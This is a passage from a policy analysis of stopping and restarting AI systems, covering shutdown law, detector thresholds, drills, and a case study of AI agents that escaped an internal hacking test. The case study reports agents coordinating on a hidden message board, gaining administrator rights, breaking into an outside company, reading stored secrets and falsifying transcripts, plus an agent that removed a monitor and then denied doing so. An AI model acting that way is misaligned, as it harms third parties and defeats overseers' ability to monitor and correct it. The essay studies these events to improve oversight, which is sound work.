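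If the company ignores an employee's recommendation, they may need to take it outside the company. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments set up disclosure channels and whistleblower safeguards for AI developers' staff. These would protect someone who reports a danger, but not necessarily an engineer who halts a $5 million service on her own judgement, so the company needs a separate rule to protect her.

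### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez studied what happens in practice using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify 1,400 incidents under rules set in advance. He then excluded those in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

In 972 of these cases, or about 80%, nobody and nothing stopped the system while the harm was under way. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete didn't count as a stop. Of the 241 stops, 76 were private decisions such as a developer's withdrawal of its product, 58 were government orders, 41 were court orders and 34 were cut-offs by platforms or cloud providers. Only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system.

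In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, someone could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the technology or the legal authority was missing.

| Type of harm | Cases where a stop was possible but something was missing | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 139 | 92% | 8% |
| Societal | 143 | 90% | 10% |
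| Informational | 286 | 83% | 17% |
| Physical | 64 | 20% | 80% |

The pattern for agents is similar to the one for physical harm. Among systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. If that holds for newer agents, giving someone permission to stop them won't help until the company has built a working switch. But the evidence about software agents is thin, because only six of those 30 cases involved them, while 23 involved vehicles or robots.

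The 80% figure doesn't measure how often attempts to stop an AI system fail, because the database collects things that went wrong and may miss stops that prevented harm. The sample also isn't representative, since deepfakes and other public harms are easier to report than failures inside a company.

The coding is also uncertain. The two models agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop would have been feasible. They can also agree on a wrong answer. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed and changed the coding of five.

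The split between missing law and missing technology is the least certain result. Perez recorded it only after resolving disagreements, so nobody knows how often the two models would have agreed on it. He also counted harmful content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, although he accepts that nobody can reliably screen it in advance. A reader who considers that problem technical would reclassify many cases as missing technology.

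### What the law requires

Perez also examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to be able to stop it, and only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to an AI system in operation. The other four require actions such as suspending a service or withdrawing a customer's licence. None of the 40 specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

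The table compares the European and Korean provisions with the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the American bill that goes furthest towards creating a power to stop AI systems.

| | Who may stop the system | On what evidence | Restart | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The human overseer of a high-risk system | Not specified | Not covered | Adopted, but postponed |
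| South Korea, emergency shutdown | The head of any central government agency may require it | Imminent harm to life or body | Not covered | In force |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security may order it | A finding that a covered incident has occurred | Not covered | A bill, not law |

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to let an overseer halt a system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that leaves it in a safe state. The article doesn't define a safe state or give any public authority the power to stop a system. A separate article requires an organisation using such a system to suspend its use if it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk. But the organisation can suspend only its own use, and it depends on the maker for much of what it knows about the system.

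The EU has put off these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the obligations for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

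Korea's 2020 provision lets an agency ask the developer, provider or user for an emergency shutdown, and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because so many agencies share the power and none has a dedicated organisation for using it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, adds no power to stop a running system, but it does fund research into how the emergency shutdown might work.

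No American AI law gives anyone the power to halt a running system, which is partly why the government used an export control against Fable 5. Representative Ted Lieu's bill would change that for companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office argues that no law now guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. The House of Representatives received the bill on 23 July 2026 and referred it to a subcommittee. It had not become law when Perez revised his article in early October.

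Under the bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order to stop, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The company would also have to preserve the model and its operating records, which would help investigators judge later whether the stop had been necessary.

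The bill would give companies up to 15 days to report an incident, which is far too long if an emergency power relies on those reports. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, the first alert came just over 30 hours before the breach. The secretary could act sooner on information from other sources, but the company would usually know first.

Perez would let governments order cloud providers and other infrastructure operators to halt an AI agent, since no law in his survey does so. He wants each emergency order to give reasons, expire after a short period unless the agency shows that it is still necessary, and state who may certify that the system can resume. Expiry would protect companies from orders that remain in force only because nobody has lifted them. It could also let a dangerous system return because an overworked agency missed a deadline, so the agency would need enough staff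 to review each order in time.

### Triggers for a national or international response

Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that no clear thresholds existed for when losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response. AI companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, and experts didn't agree on the best warning signs. They recommend that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly, and that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control.

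Several laws and proposals do set triggers of their own, and many of these apply before anyone has confirmed harm.

| Law or proposal | Can act before harm | Needs harm first | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Interference with a shutdown, hiding from monitoring, loss of control | Ten deaths or $100 million of damage | The government may order a stop |
| South Korea, emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body | – | An agency may require a shutdown |
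| Vietnam's AI law | A finding that a system already in use risks serious harm (temporary rule) | Serious incidents | Suspension or recall |
| California and New York | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Some other incidents | The company reports it |
| EU Code of Practice | The company judges the risk unacceptable | Serious incidents, such as damage to critical infrastructure | Withdrawal of the model in the first case, a report in the second |
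| Shanghai AI Laboratory framework | The model's abilities cross a set line | – | More safeguards, or limits on release |
| Gomez and Machado | Help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model, loss of control | Severe or spreading harm | International escalation |

The early triggers in the Kill Switch Act would catch some minor incidents. The OpenAI agent that removed a monitor in October and then told the user it hadn't might well qualify, although nobody reported any damage. The bill allows for this by requiring the secretary's response to be proportionate.

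The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing, which could exempt a serious incident. OpenAI's agents were in an internal test before they attacked Hugging Face, so the company could have argued that the exclusion applied. The government could have replied that the bill describes such testing as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. It would be better to settle whether the exclusion still applies in such a case before an emergency.

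*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares how quickly companies must report incidents to the authorities. California allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law generally allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The voluntary European code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. Perez points out that the two American laws don't specify what officials should do with a report they receive, or give them the power to stop the system.

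China's guidelines for emergencies involving generative AI sort incidents into four levels of severity and divide the work into four phases, from prevention and early warning to response and recovery. The Shanghai framework applies before any incident occurs, because its triggers are a model's abilities. A model that approaches a "yellow line" calls for more protection and oversight, and one that crosses a "red line" can face limits on further development or release. But staff can't use these lines to detect whether a model already in use has begun to misbehave.

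Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, set out eight criteria for deciding when one country's incident should concern others. The first two require that AI was a cause and that the incident is within scope, which excludes military use, for example. The third is a short list of events that trigger escalation immediately, including a developer's loss of control and the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The next four cover whether the incident is part of a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether containing it takes several countries, and whether irreversible harm reaches beyond one country. The last allows an alert after a near miss that reveals a danger to others.

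The immediate triggers exist because the company that first notices a problem may never see the harm. A developer can discover that someone has stolen its model, but the thief may use it months later in another country. If the rules require proof of harm, the warning comes too late to help. When harm builds up across many small events, as in a manipulation campaign, no single company sees enough of them to report. Gomez and Machado found that investigative journalists and national intelligence services had detected some campaigns that left no sign in any developer's systems.

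Early triggers will produce false alarms, and governments may stop taking alerts seriously if too many are false. But an international alert is much less disruptive than an international shutdown, so governments can reasonably send one on weaker evidence. Gomez and Machado's criteria cover only when to escalate. Unless governments also agree on who may order a stop in each country, they could all receive an alert and each wait for another to act.

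## Restarting safely and correcting the threshold

The laws and policies that Perez surveyed give little guidance on when to put a stopped AI system back into service or what evidence to preserve after a stop. For now, operators have to write their own procedure. Perez describes the staged return of Fable 5 as the kind of orderly reopening that rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect.

### From the stop to the restart

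Suppose the company that sells AI agents has shut down its whole service after two detectors flagged the same session. Staff first have to confirm that the activity has ended. They should look for jobs still running, programs the agent started and passwords that still work, because a stop command may leave some of these active even when it reports success. By 23 July 2026, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work using the family of models behind the Hugging Face break-in. It then found another version, which had little traffic, and shut that down on 29 July.

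Staff should copy the evidence before they clean up, unless the danger is still growing. They need the logs, the agent's written reasoning and the exact version of the model. OpenAI had preserved files from an outside account that its agents used, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. The credentials helped the two companies realize they were investigating the same break-in.

The next step is to find the cause. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations in early July before it understood what its agents had been doing, and the breach followed within days. Staff should be able to test their explanation. If they think a faulty instruction caused the behaviour, they can remove it from an isolated copy of the system to see whether the behaviour stops, then put it back to see whether the behaviour returns. If they can't find the cause, they can still restart work in which the same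 behaviour would do no harm.

Staff also have to decide whether the trip was false, and they should be allowed to say they don't know. If two of 20 trips were real, 12 were false and six remain unexplained, then between 60% and 90% were false. People who want the system back on will be tempted to count all six as false, which makes the detector look worse than it may be.

The company can then restore service in stages and watch for the problem to return. A small first stage limits the harm, but a rare fault can take a long time to appear. If a fault occurs in one session out of 10,000, there is a 5% chance that it won't appear in 30,000 sessions. The company normally runs 10 million sessions a year, so 30,000 sessions take about a day at full traffic and proportionally longer in a smaller stage.

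| Share of normal traffic restored | Time needed to watch 30,000 sessions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 110 days |
| 10% | 11 days |
| 100% | Just over a day |

The company can shorten the wait by running recorded sessions through an isolated copy, though an agent may behave differently there.

Alarms deserve more weight during this period. The chance of danger after one alarm is normally 0.0095%, but it rises to 8.7% if the company now fears that one session in 10,000 is dangerous. That is above the 5.5% threshold for a full shutdown, so a company that can't count on noticing a failed suspension should shut the system down again without waiting for a second detector to raise an alarm.

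### Who should prove that the system is safe

Suppose the shutdown costs $1 million an hour, or $24 million a day, and restarting with the danger still present would lead to the $1 billion loss. If another day of testing would cut the chance that the danger remains from 5% to 2%, it would prevent an expected loss of $30 million, which is more than the day costs. But a sales director who gives outsiders' losses a tenth of the weight of the company's own would value the test at $3 million and restart at once, so someone else should judge the evidence.

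The engineer who made the repair isn't the ideal person to test it either, even if she has no interest in sales, because she will probably test for the fault she had in mind when she fixed it. She should explain the repair to a reviewer, who then tries to make the system fail again.

A reviewer can be too cautious as well. If a second day of testing would cut the chance only from 2% to 1%, it would prevent an expected loss of $10 million but cost $24 million, so the company should restart without it. A reviewer who gets blamed for bad restarts, but never for long shutdowns, may ask for the extra day anyway. The company can reduce this problem by writing the restart criteria in advance and setting a deadline for the reviewer to either approve the restart or say which criterion the system hasn't met. The system stays off in the meantime.

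OpenAI's new incident protocol will specify who decides to stop a system and who decides to restore it. For small stops, the person who wants the work to continue may also be the one who approves it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), when the company's monitoring pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be asked to review the action before continuing. This is convenient after a false alarm, but it gives little protection if the user asked for something harmful or doesn't understand what the agent is doing.

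### How a slow restart raises the cost of the next trip

The cost of a shutdown includes the time it takes to restart. At $1 million an hour, the $5 million in the earlier calculations covers five hours of downtime. If the restart takes longer than that, the company needs a higher probability of danger to justify shutting down instead of suspending one customer's agents.

| Total time out of service | Cost of the shutdown | Threshold for a full shutdown |
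|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | $5 million | 5.5% |
| 1 day | $24 million | 27% |
| 3 days | $72 million | 80% |
| 5 days | $120 million | None |

As before, the threshold is the extra cost divided by the $90 million value of the extra protection. A five-day shutdown costs more than that, so on these figures it wouldn't be worthwhile even if the danger were certain. Managers who remember a painful restart may also refuse the next shutdown without weighing its costs and benefits.

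The company can restart faster if, before any shutdown, it regularly saves agents' work, writes the restart tests and lists which customers most need the service. Skipping the tests would also save time, but it would make the company more likely to restart a dangerous system.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their work during the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's August pauses to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. Anthropic stopped some of its work after its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses these incidents.

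| Pause | Trigger | Scope | Length | Condition for restart | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The break-in and the early evidence about Astra | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger, tested environments and wider monitoring | "Great cost and delays" from the security work as a whole |
| OpenAI, largest run | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place | No separate figure |
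| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | Repairs after break-out tests, and better monitoring and shutdown systems | None found |
| Anthropic, outside tests | Claude models broke into real systems | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | "Several weeks", to 31 August | An automatic block on escape attempts, and rules for testers | No separate figure |
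| Anthropic, training | Concern about rewarding models for evading monitoring | Some higher-risk training exercises | Several weeks, with some still on hold on 31 August | A new safeguard, and human review of some exercises | No separate figure |

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after its September pause, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the training now runs without internet access.

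Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environment. They found previously unknown software flaws and setup mistakes, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and says the tests revealed no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A more difficult route could still exist, so OpenAI also relies on monitoring and on being able to stop the work. Better shutdown systems were therefore an important condition for restarting, particularly because the kill switch had reportedly failed in the September incident.

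The Straits Times reports that METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs. A reviewer who had asked for the repairs would normally want to test them before approving a restart.

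The August conditions mostly list work to complete, such as strengthening the environments, without defining what result would be good enough. OpenAI did use smaller training runs to check its models' behaviour and its safeguards before restarting the largest one. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The September incident came about three weeks after the largest run restarted, which is a good reason to repeat the tests once work has resumed. The incident doesn't prove the restart was premature, because someone can make a configuration error after any review.

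Anthropic's pauses were narrower. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the company also briefly halted its internal cyber evaluations. The company's new classifier looks for a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that outside testers must now keep models offline by default, check the environment before testing and monitor throughout.

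Anthropic resumed testing before it had finished investigating, as ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* points out. This is easier to defend for isolated tests than for ordinary use, because a model without internet access can do much less harm, whatever caused the earlier incidents. But Anthropic blamed those incidents partly on the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, which better isolation doesn't change.

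The costs are hard to compare. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting staff time or delayed models. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, though not all of that work was related to the pauses. Without an estimate of what the delays cost, outsiders can't work out how likely danger would have to be before either company paused again.

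### Testing a shutdown that is rarely used

Staff can test a fallback shutdown in several ways, each of which misses something.

| Test | What it checks | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test, such as stopping one harmless job | Credentials, the stop command and its route | Staff time and one job | Problems that appear only when everything stops at once |
| Full drill | The whole shutdown and the restart | As much as a false trip | An agent that resists, and rare faults |
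| Inserted test alarm | Whether staff receive an alert and respond correctly | Staff time, and some trust in alarms | Dangers unlike the test case |
| Replay of a past incident | Whether the monitor would now detect it | Computing time | New kinds of incident |

Process plants use partial tests on their shutdown valves. Staff close a valve a small part of the way, which shows that it isn't stuck without stopping the flow. In the earlier engineering example, a single device had a 3.3% chance of failing when needed. Suppose a partial test can find 60% of hidden faults, and staff make these tests 12 times as often as full ones. The chance of failure falls to

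0.6 × 3.3%/12 + 0.4 × 3.3% ≈ 1.5%.

More partial tests can't bring it below 1.3%, because only a full test finds the other 40% of faults.

Full drills reveal those faults, but the company can't practically run enough of them to prove that the shutdown is very reliable. To be 95% confident that it works at least 99% of the time, the company would need about 300 successful drills in a row, which would take 25 years at one a month. It can get more evidence by using the same stop command for everyday pauses and by drilling one part of the service at a time. A faster restart also helps, because each drill then interrupts the service for less time.

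Inserted alarms test the people who respond to them. Airports similarly project images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. People tend to miss things they rarely see. In a laboratory experiment published by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of the target objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

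OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work, and decoys to expose agents that access things they shouldn't. An AI company can also test its staff by creating a harmless dummy job, making it look dangerous and seeing whether the person on duty stops it. Staff should treat the alarm as real until the job has stopped, and the company should then tell them immediately that it was a test. If tests are too frequent, staff may start to assume that every alarm is a test.

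In each test, the company should measure the time from the alarm to the confirmed stop. Timing only until someone gives the order would have missed OpenAI's extra model version, which ran for six more days. The average can also hide slow stops. If staff stop the dummy job in eight minutes in 18 tests and in 50 minutes in the other two, the average is about 12 minutes, but the two slow stops would have been too late for an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face.

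### Revising the threshold from experience

The company should revise the trip threshold when experience changes one of the estimates behind it, for example when a restart takes a day instead of five hours. A false trip is mostly evidence about the detector, and so about how likely the next alarm is to indicate real danger.

A period without any danger gives information about the base rate, but usually less than people think. If the chance of danger in each session is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the danger per session. Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

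After 1,000 sessions without danger, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous sessions is 0.3%. For a company with 10 million sessions a year, that allows up to 30,000 dangerous sessions a year. After 1,000,000 sessions without danger, the bound is three in a million, or 30 a year, while the calculations so far have assumed one a year.

The rule also assumes that staff would have noticed every dangerous session. If they notice only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. And if the company replaces the model, sessions with the old one may provide little evidence about the new one.

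The same caution applies to tests. In simulations based on the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reports that the older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and that Astra never did. This is a clear improvement, but if OpenAI had run 200 independent tests, for example, the upper bound on Astra's attack rate would still be 1.5%.

Suppose the company initially considers three rates of danger equally likely.

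| Dangerous sessions a year | Chance of a year with none | How likely this rate is after a year with none | How likely this rate is after one dangerous session in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every ten years | 90% | 71% | 2% |
| One | 37% | 29% | 17% |
| Ten | 0.005% | 0.004% | 81% |

A year without a dangerous session all but rules out a rate of ten a year, but it barely helps to distinguish between the two lower rates. One dangerous session in the first month is much more informative.

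A year without a disaster is even weaker evidence, because most dangerous sessions may not end in one. If disasters happen once every 20 years on average, 95% of years pass without one, compared with 99% if they happen once a century. By the rule of three, the company would need 300 years without a disaster to be 95% confident that they happen no more than once a century.

It is also easy to read too much into a run of false trips. If danger is real 8.3% of the time when both detectors sound, there is about a one-in-five chance that 18 shutdowns in a row will be false. The company would need about 55 in a row, costing $275 million, to be 95% confident that the true figure is below the 5.5% threshold. It should investigate each false trip without waiting for that many. If all 18 came from the same software update, they count as one mistake, and the company should repair the detector.

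The company has to check what a detector would miss before making it less sensitive. In the first example, with 1,000 sessions, raising the threshold from 5% to 50% avoided 36 false trips but missed three more dangerous sessions. The change is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous session does less harm than 12 false trips. Staff will overlook the three missed sessions if they look only at the list of false trips.

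The company can test the higher threshold on past incidents and simulated attacks. It can also keep the old threshold for a trial period and record which stops the new one would not have triggered. Staff should examine all of those stops, because checking only ten of the 39 would leave a 40% chance of missing all the dangerous ones.

OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, and plans to keep adjusting them to reduce this. Users will complain about needless interruptions but not about dangers that neither the monitor nor anyone else noticed, so a company that adjusts its safeguards only in response to complaints will keep making them less sensitive.

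## A stop that came late: OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since late May. The dates here come from OpenAI's technical report unless another source is named, and all times are UTC.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. They were supposed to work separately, without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a Redwood Research employee, found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

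### What staff knew and what they decided

| Date | What staff knew | What they did | What came out later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen an agent use an improvised message board, and agents reach the internet without permission | No stop followed | Agents had been leaving each other messages since 12 May |
| 27 June | Agents in ExploitGym were using a message board and moving through the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | The day before, agents had gained administrator rights over a shared internal service |
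| 4–7 July | That service had crashed, and someone had taken control of it | Rebuilt it, closed the known holes and resumed testing | The models had learned during training to cooperate and look for ways out |
| 8–13 July | Nothing about the attack | Nothing | Agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected | OpenAI's own agents were responsible |
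| 19 July | Someone was using internal accounts in an unusual way | Traced this to ExploitGym and began stopping it | Agents had gained much wider access while staff investigated |
| 20 July | Credentials its agents held matched some stolen from Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test entirely | Other work still used the same models |

### The signs in May and June

The team that noticed the message board in late May could have paused the agents involved and told the people responsible for security. If the behaviour had turned out to be harmless, this would have taken some staff time and interrupted a few training sessions. One sighting was enough reason to search for others, though not to shut down a model. If the search had found many agents exchanging messages, OpenAI would have had good reason to halt that kind of training.

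On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network. On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and worked out much of what had caused it, including that the agents were using a message board and moving through the network. They still advised that the test could continue, and nobody stopped the agents.

OpenAI's report doesn't give the staff's reasons. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, so staff may have thought the test was working as intended, even though the agents' task was to attack a practice target, not OpenAI's network. An operator can avoid judging under pressure whether an attack is part of the test by pausing any run that leaves the test's boundaries, whatever the agents are trying to do.

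Pausing ExploitGym would have been fairly cheap, because no customer depended on it. Suppose a pause cost $500,000 and had a 90% chance of preventing a $10 million loss. It would have been worthwhile if the chance of that loss without a pause was above 5.6%. The $10 million is within the range that experts gave Fortune for the cost of the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the break-in, and it excludes the harm to Hugging Face and the delays to training.

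Staff couldn't have known that figure in June, but they knew that the agents had already got past one boundary. They could also have known what such agents were capable of, because published tests had already shown that models without safeguards could find and exploit flaws in real software, according to an analysis by the research group Epoch AI cited in The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

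Staff could also have removed some of the tasks. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and its creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI later found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. In June, staff could have checked which tasks the agents on the board were stuck on, but they had no particular reason to think impossible tasks were causing the trouble.

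Discovering that agents had administrator rights would have justified the next stage, halting all such tests. The agents had gained these rights on 26 June, so a search during a pause might have revealed this the next day. OpenAI found out on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had crashed the service.

### The restart on 7 July

OpenAI responded more forcefully in July. It took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service with the known vulnerabilities fixed. METR reports that OpenAI also paused some evaluations. Testing resumed on 7 July.

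This was a reasonable repair given what the leaders of the response knew. They had found a security hole and closed it. But they didn't know how important the message board was, although one team had seen it in May and on-call staff had seen it in June. If they had known that agents were cooperating to get around restrictions, they would have had reason to suspect the models as well as the service.

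OpenAI could probably have found the evidence in the agents' messages, which should have been in the storage it had preserved from the old service. The tests were already paused, so reading the messages before restarting would have added only the cost of a longer pause. Suppose another day cost $500,000 and a bad restart would cost $10 million. A day's reading would then have been worthwhile if it had more than a 5% chance of preventing a bad restart.

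OpenAI could also have restarted with fewer agents. METR reports that researchers launched tens of thousands at once. A small first stage can easily miss a rare fault, but this one appeared quickly. The first runs METR examined began at about 21:00 on 7 July, and agents in the cybersecurity tests had reached the internet by 00:06. Fewer agents might have taken longer to find each other, but even one reaching the internet would have justified stopping again.

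### Twelve days without a stop

OpenAI has monitors that read models' written reasoning, but they weren't running during these tests. A monitor that only alerted staff could have run without affecting the agents' scores.

On the night of 9 July, the primary response, network controls, blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then found another way out. OpenAI's report mentions no alert about either event, so staff apparently had no sign that they needed the fallback shutdown.

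Agents broke into Hugging Face early on 11 July. METR counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment. All 11 agents that METR ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that morning.

METR doesn't know why these agents stopped, but thinks some outside process probably killed them before they had used up their computing budgets. OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack, so this was probably not a response to it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The missed shutdown could therefore have led to more damage than it did, because an apparent accident and Hugging Face's own defences cut the attack short.

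Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and blamed an "autonomous AI agent system", according to The Decoder. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask about its own data. OpenAI could also have searched its own logs for connections to Hugging Face, which would have taken some staff time but interrupted nothing. It had reason to do so, because few organisations were running thousands of hacking agents, and OpenAI's agents had taken over one of its internal services less than two weeks earlier.

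That suspicion alone justified the search, but not shutting down a model. A match would have justified stopping every hacking test immediately. But the people who wrote to Hugging Face may not have known about the earlier incidents. If they didn't, the failure to pass on what staff had seen in May and June was still causing harm in mid-July.

The agents had meanwhile turned to OpenAI's own network. On 19 July, a security tool raised an alarm at 12:03. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for that tool's sensors. Staff began stopping the active tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alarm.

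OpenAI's later 30-minute rule might have prevented this. If staff had received a page immediately and paused the tests at 12:33, they would have acted more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. But they connected the alarm to ExploitGym only after investigating, so at 12:33 they may not have known which tests to pause. Until they found out, they could have suspended the accounts in the alert, at the risk of interrupting other research that depended on those accounts.

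### Why the stop kept widening

| Date | What OpenAI stopped | What could still continue |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, from 17:37 | ExploitGym runs in progress | New runs, until OpenAI had blocked them everywhere |
| 20 July | Every new ExploitGym run, and at first all outgoing network traffic from research test environments | Other work with the same models |
| By 23 July | All work with the research model's family, as far as staff knew | A version that staff had overlooked |
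| 25 July | All training and inference (running a model to produce output) on the research model and models derived from it | The overlooked version |
| 29 July | The overlooked version | None that OpenAI has reported |

Stopping the active runs was a sensible first step because staff could do it before they understood the cause, but it didn't remove the access the agents had already gained. In the early hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 places where agents had exchanged messages. Otherwise, agents launched later could have continued the earlier agents' work.

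Something similar had happened on 19 July, when agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights. This model belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing for release. Shutting down only the research model that led the Hugging Face attack would have left that route open, so OpenAI also had to stop the test and clean up the systems it had used.

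OpenAI also had to stop the model outside the test, because part of the problem came from its training. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them, and that some had earned rewards by doing so. The agents had also shared more and more unauthorized information with each other. Blocking ExploitGym didn't remove these behaviors, which could have appeared in any other task where the model had tools.

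Further training could have strengthened the model's habits, and models derived from it might have inherited them, so there was good reason to include both training and derived models in the shutdown. OpenAI doesn't explain why it still had to stop training and inference on 25 July, two days after reporting that it had shut down all work with the model family. The earlier list may have left out some training or derived models, as it left out the version that staff found on 29 July.

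On the afternoon of 19 July, staff knew only of unusual activity in one test, so immediately shutting down the whole model family might have looked excessive. By 20 July they knew that the agents had broken into another company, and from then on the case for shutting down the family was strong. The research model wasn't meant for release, so a needless shutdown would have delayed research without interrupting service to any customer.

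### Whether OpenAI's present monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI claims that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible, but it is weaker evidence for the monitoring than it sounds.

One problem with the replay is that OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. The quick alert in September is better evidence, though it is only one case and also involved a model reaching the internet.

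This incident was also easy for a running monitor to catch. METR found that 76 agents had posted on the main message board within six hours of the first message. If a monitor had an independent 5% chance of flagging each agent, it would have had a 98% chance of flagging at least one. An attack by a single agent would be much harder to catch, so the replay doesn't show how well the monitor would handle one.

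The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing, which would have made them easier to catch. They often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. METR found that the agents that were interested in altering their records wanted to fool the test's automatic scorer, not people.

The replay's reliability also depends on whether the monitor received accurate records. METR found that at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined contained actions that agents had falsified, all in small experiments. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR and OpenAI may be describing different records, but OpenAI should check this before relying on the replay, because its monitor reads agents' actions as well as their reasoning.

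OpenAI's summary gives the time of the alert but not the false-alarm rate, which is how often the same monitor would have raised an alert over harmless agents. Suppose the monitor had watched 20,000 agents, 1,200 of which were using the message board.

| Share of the other 18,800 agents wrongly flagged | False alarms | Staff time at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19 | About 9 hours |
| 1% | 188 | 94 hours |
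| 10% | 1,880 | 940 hours |

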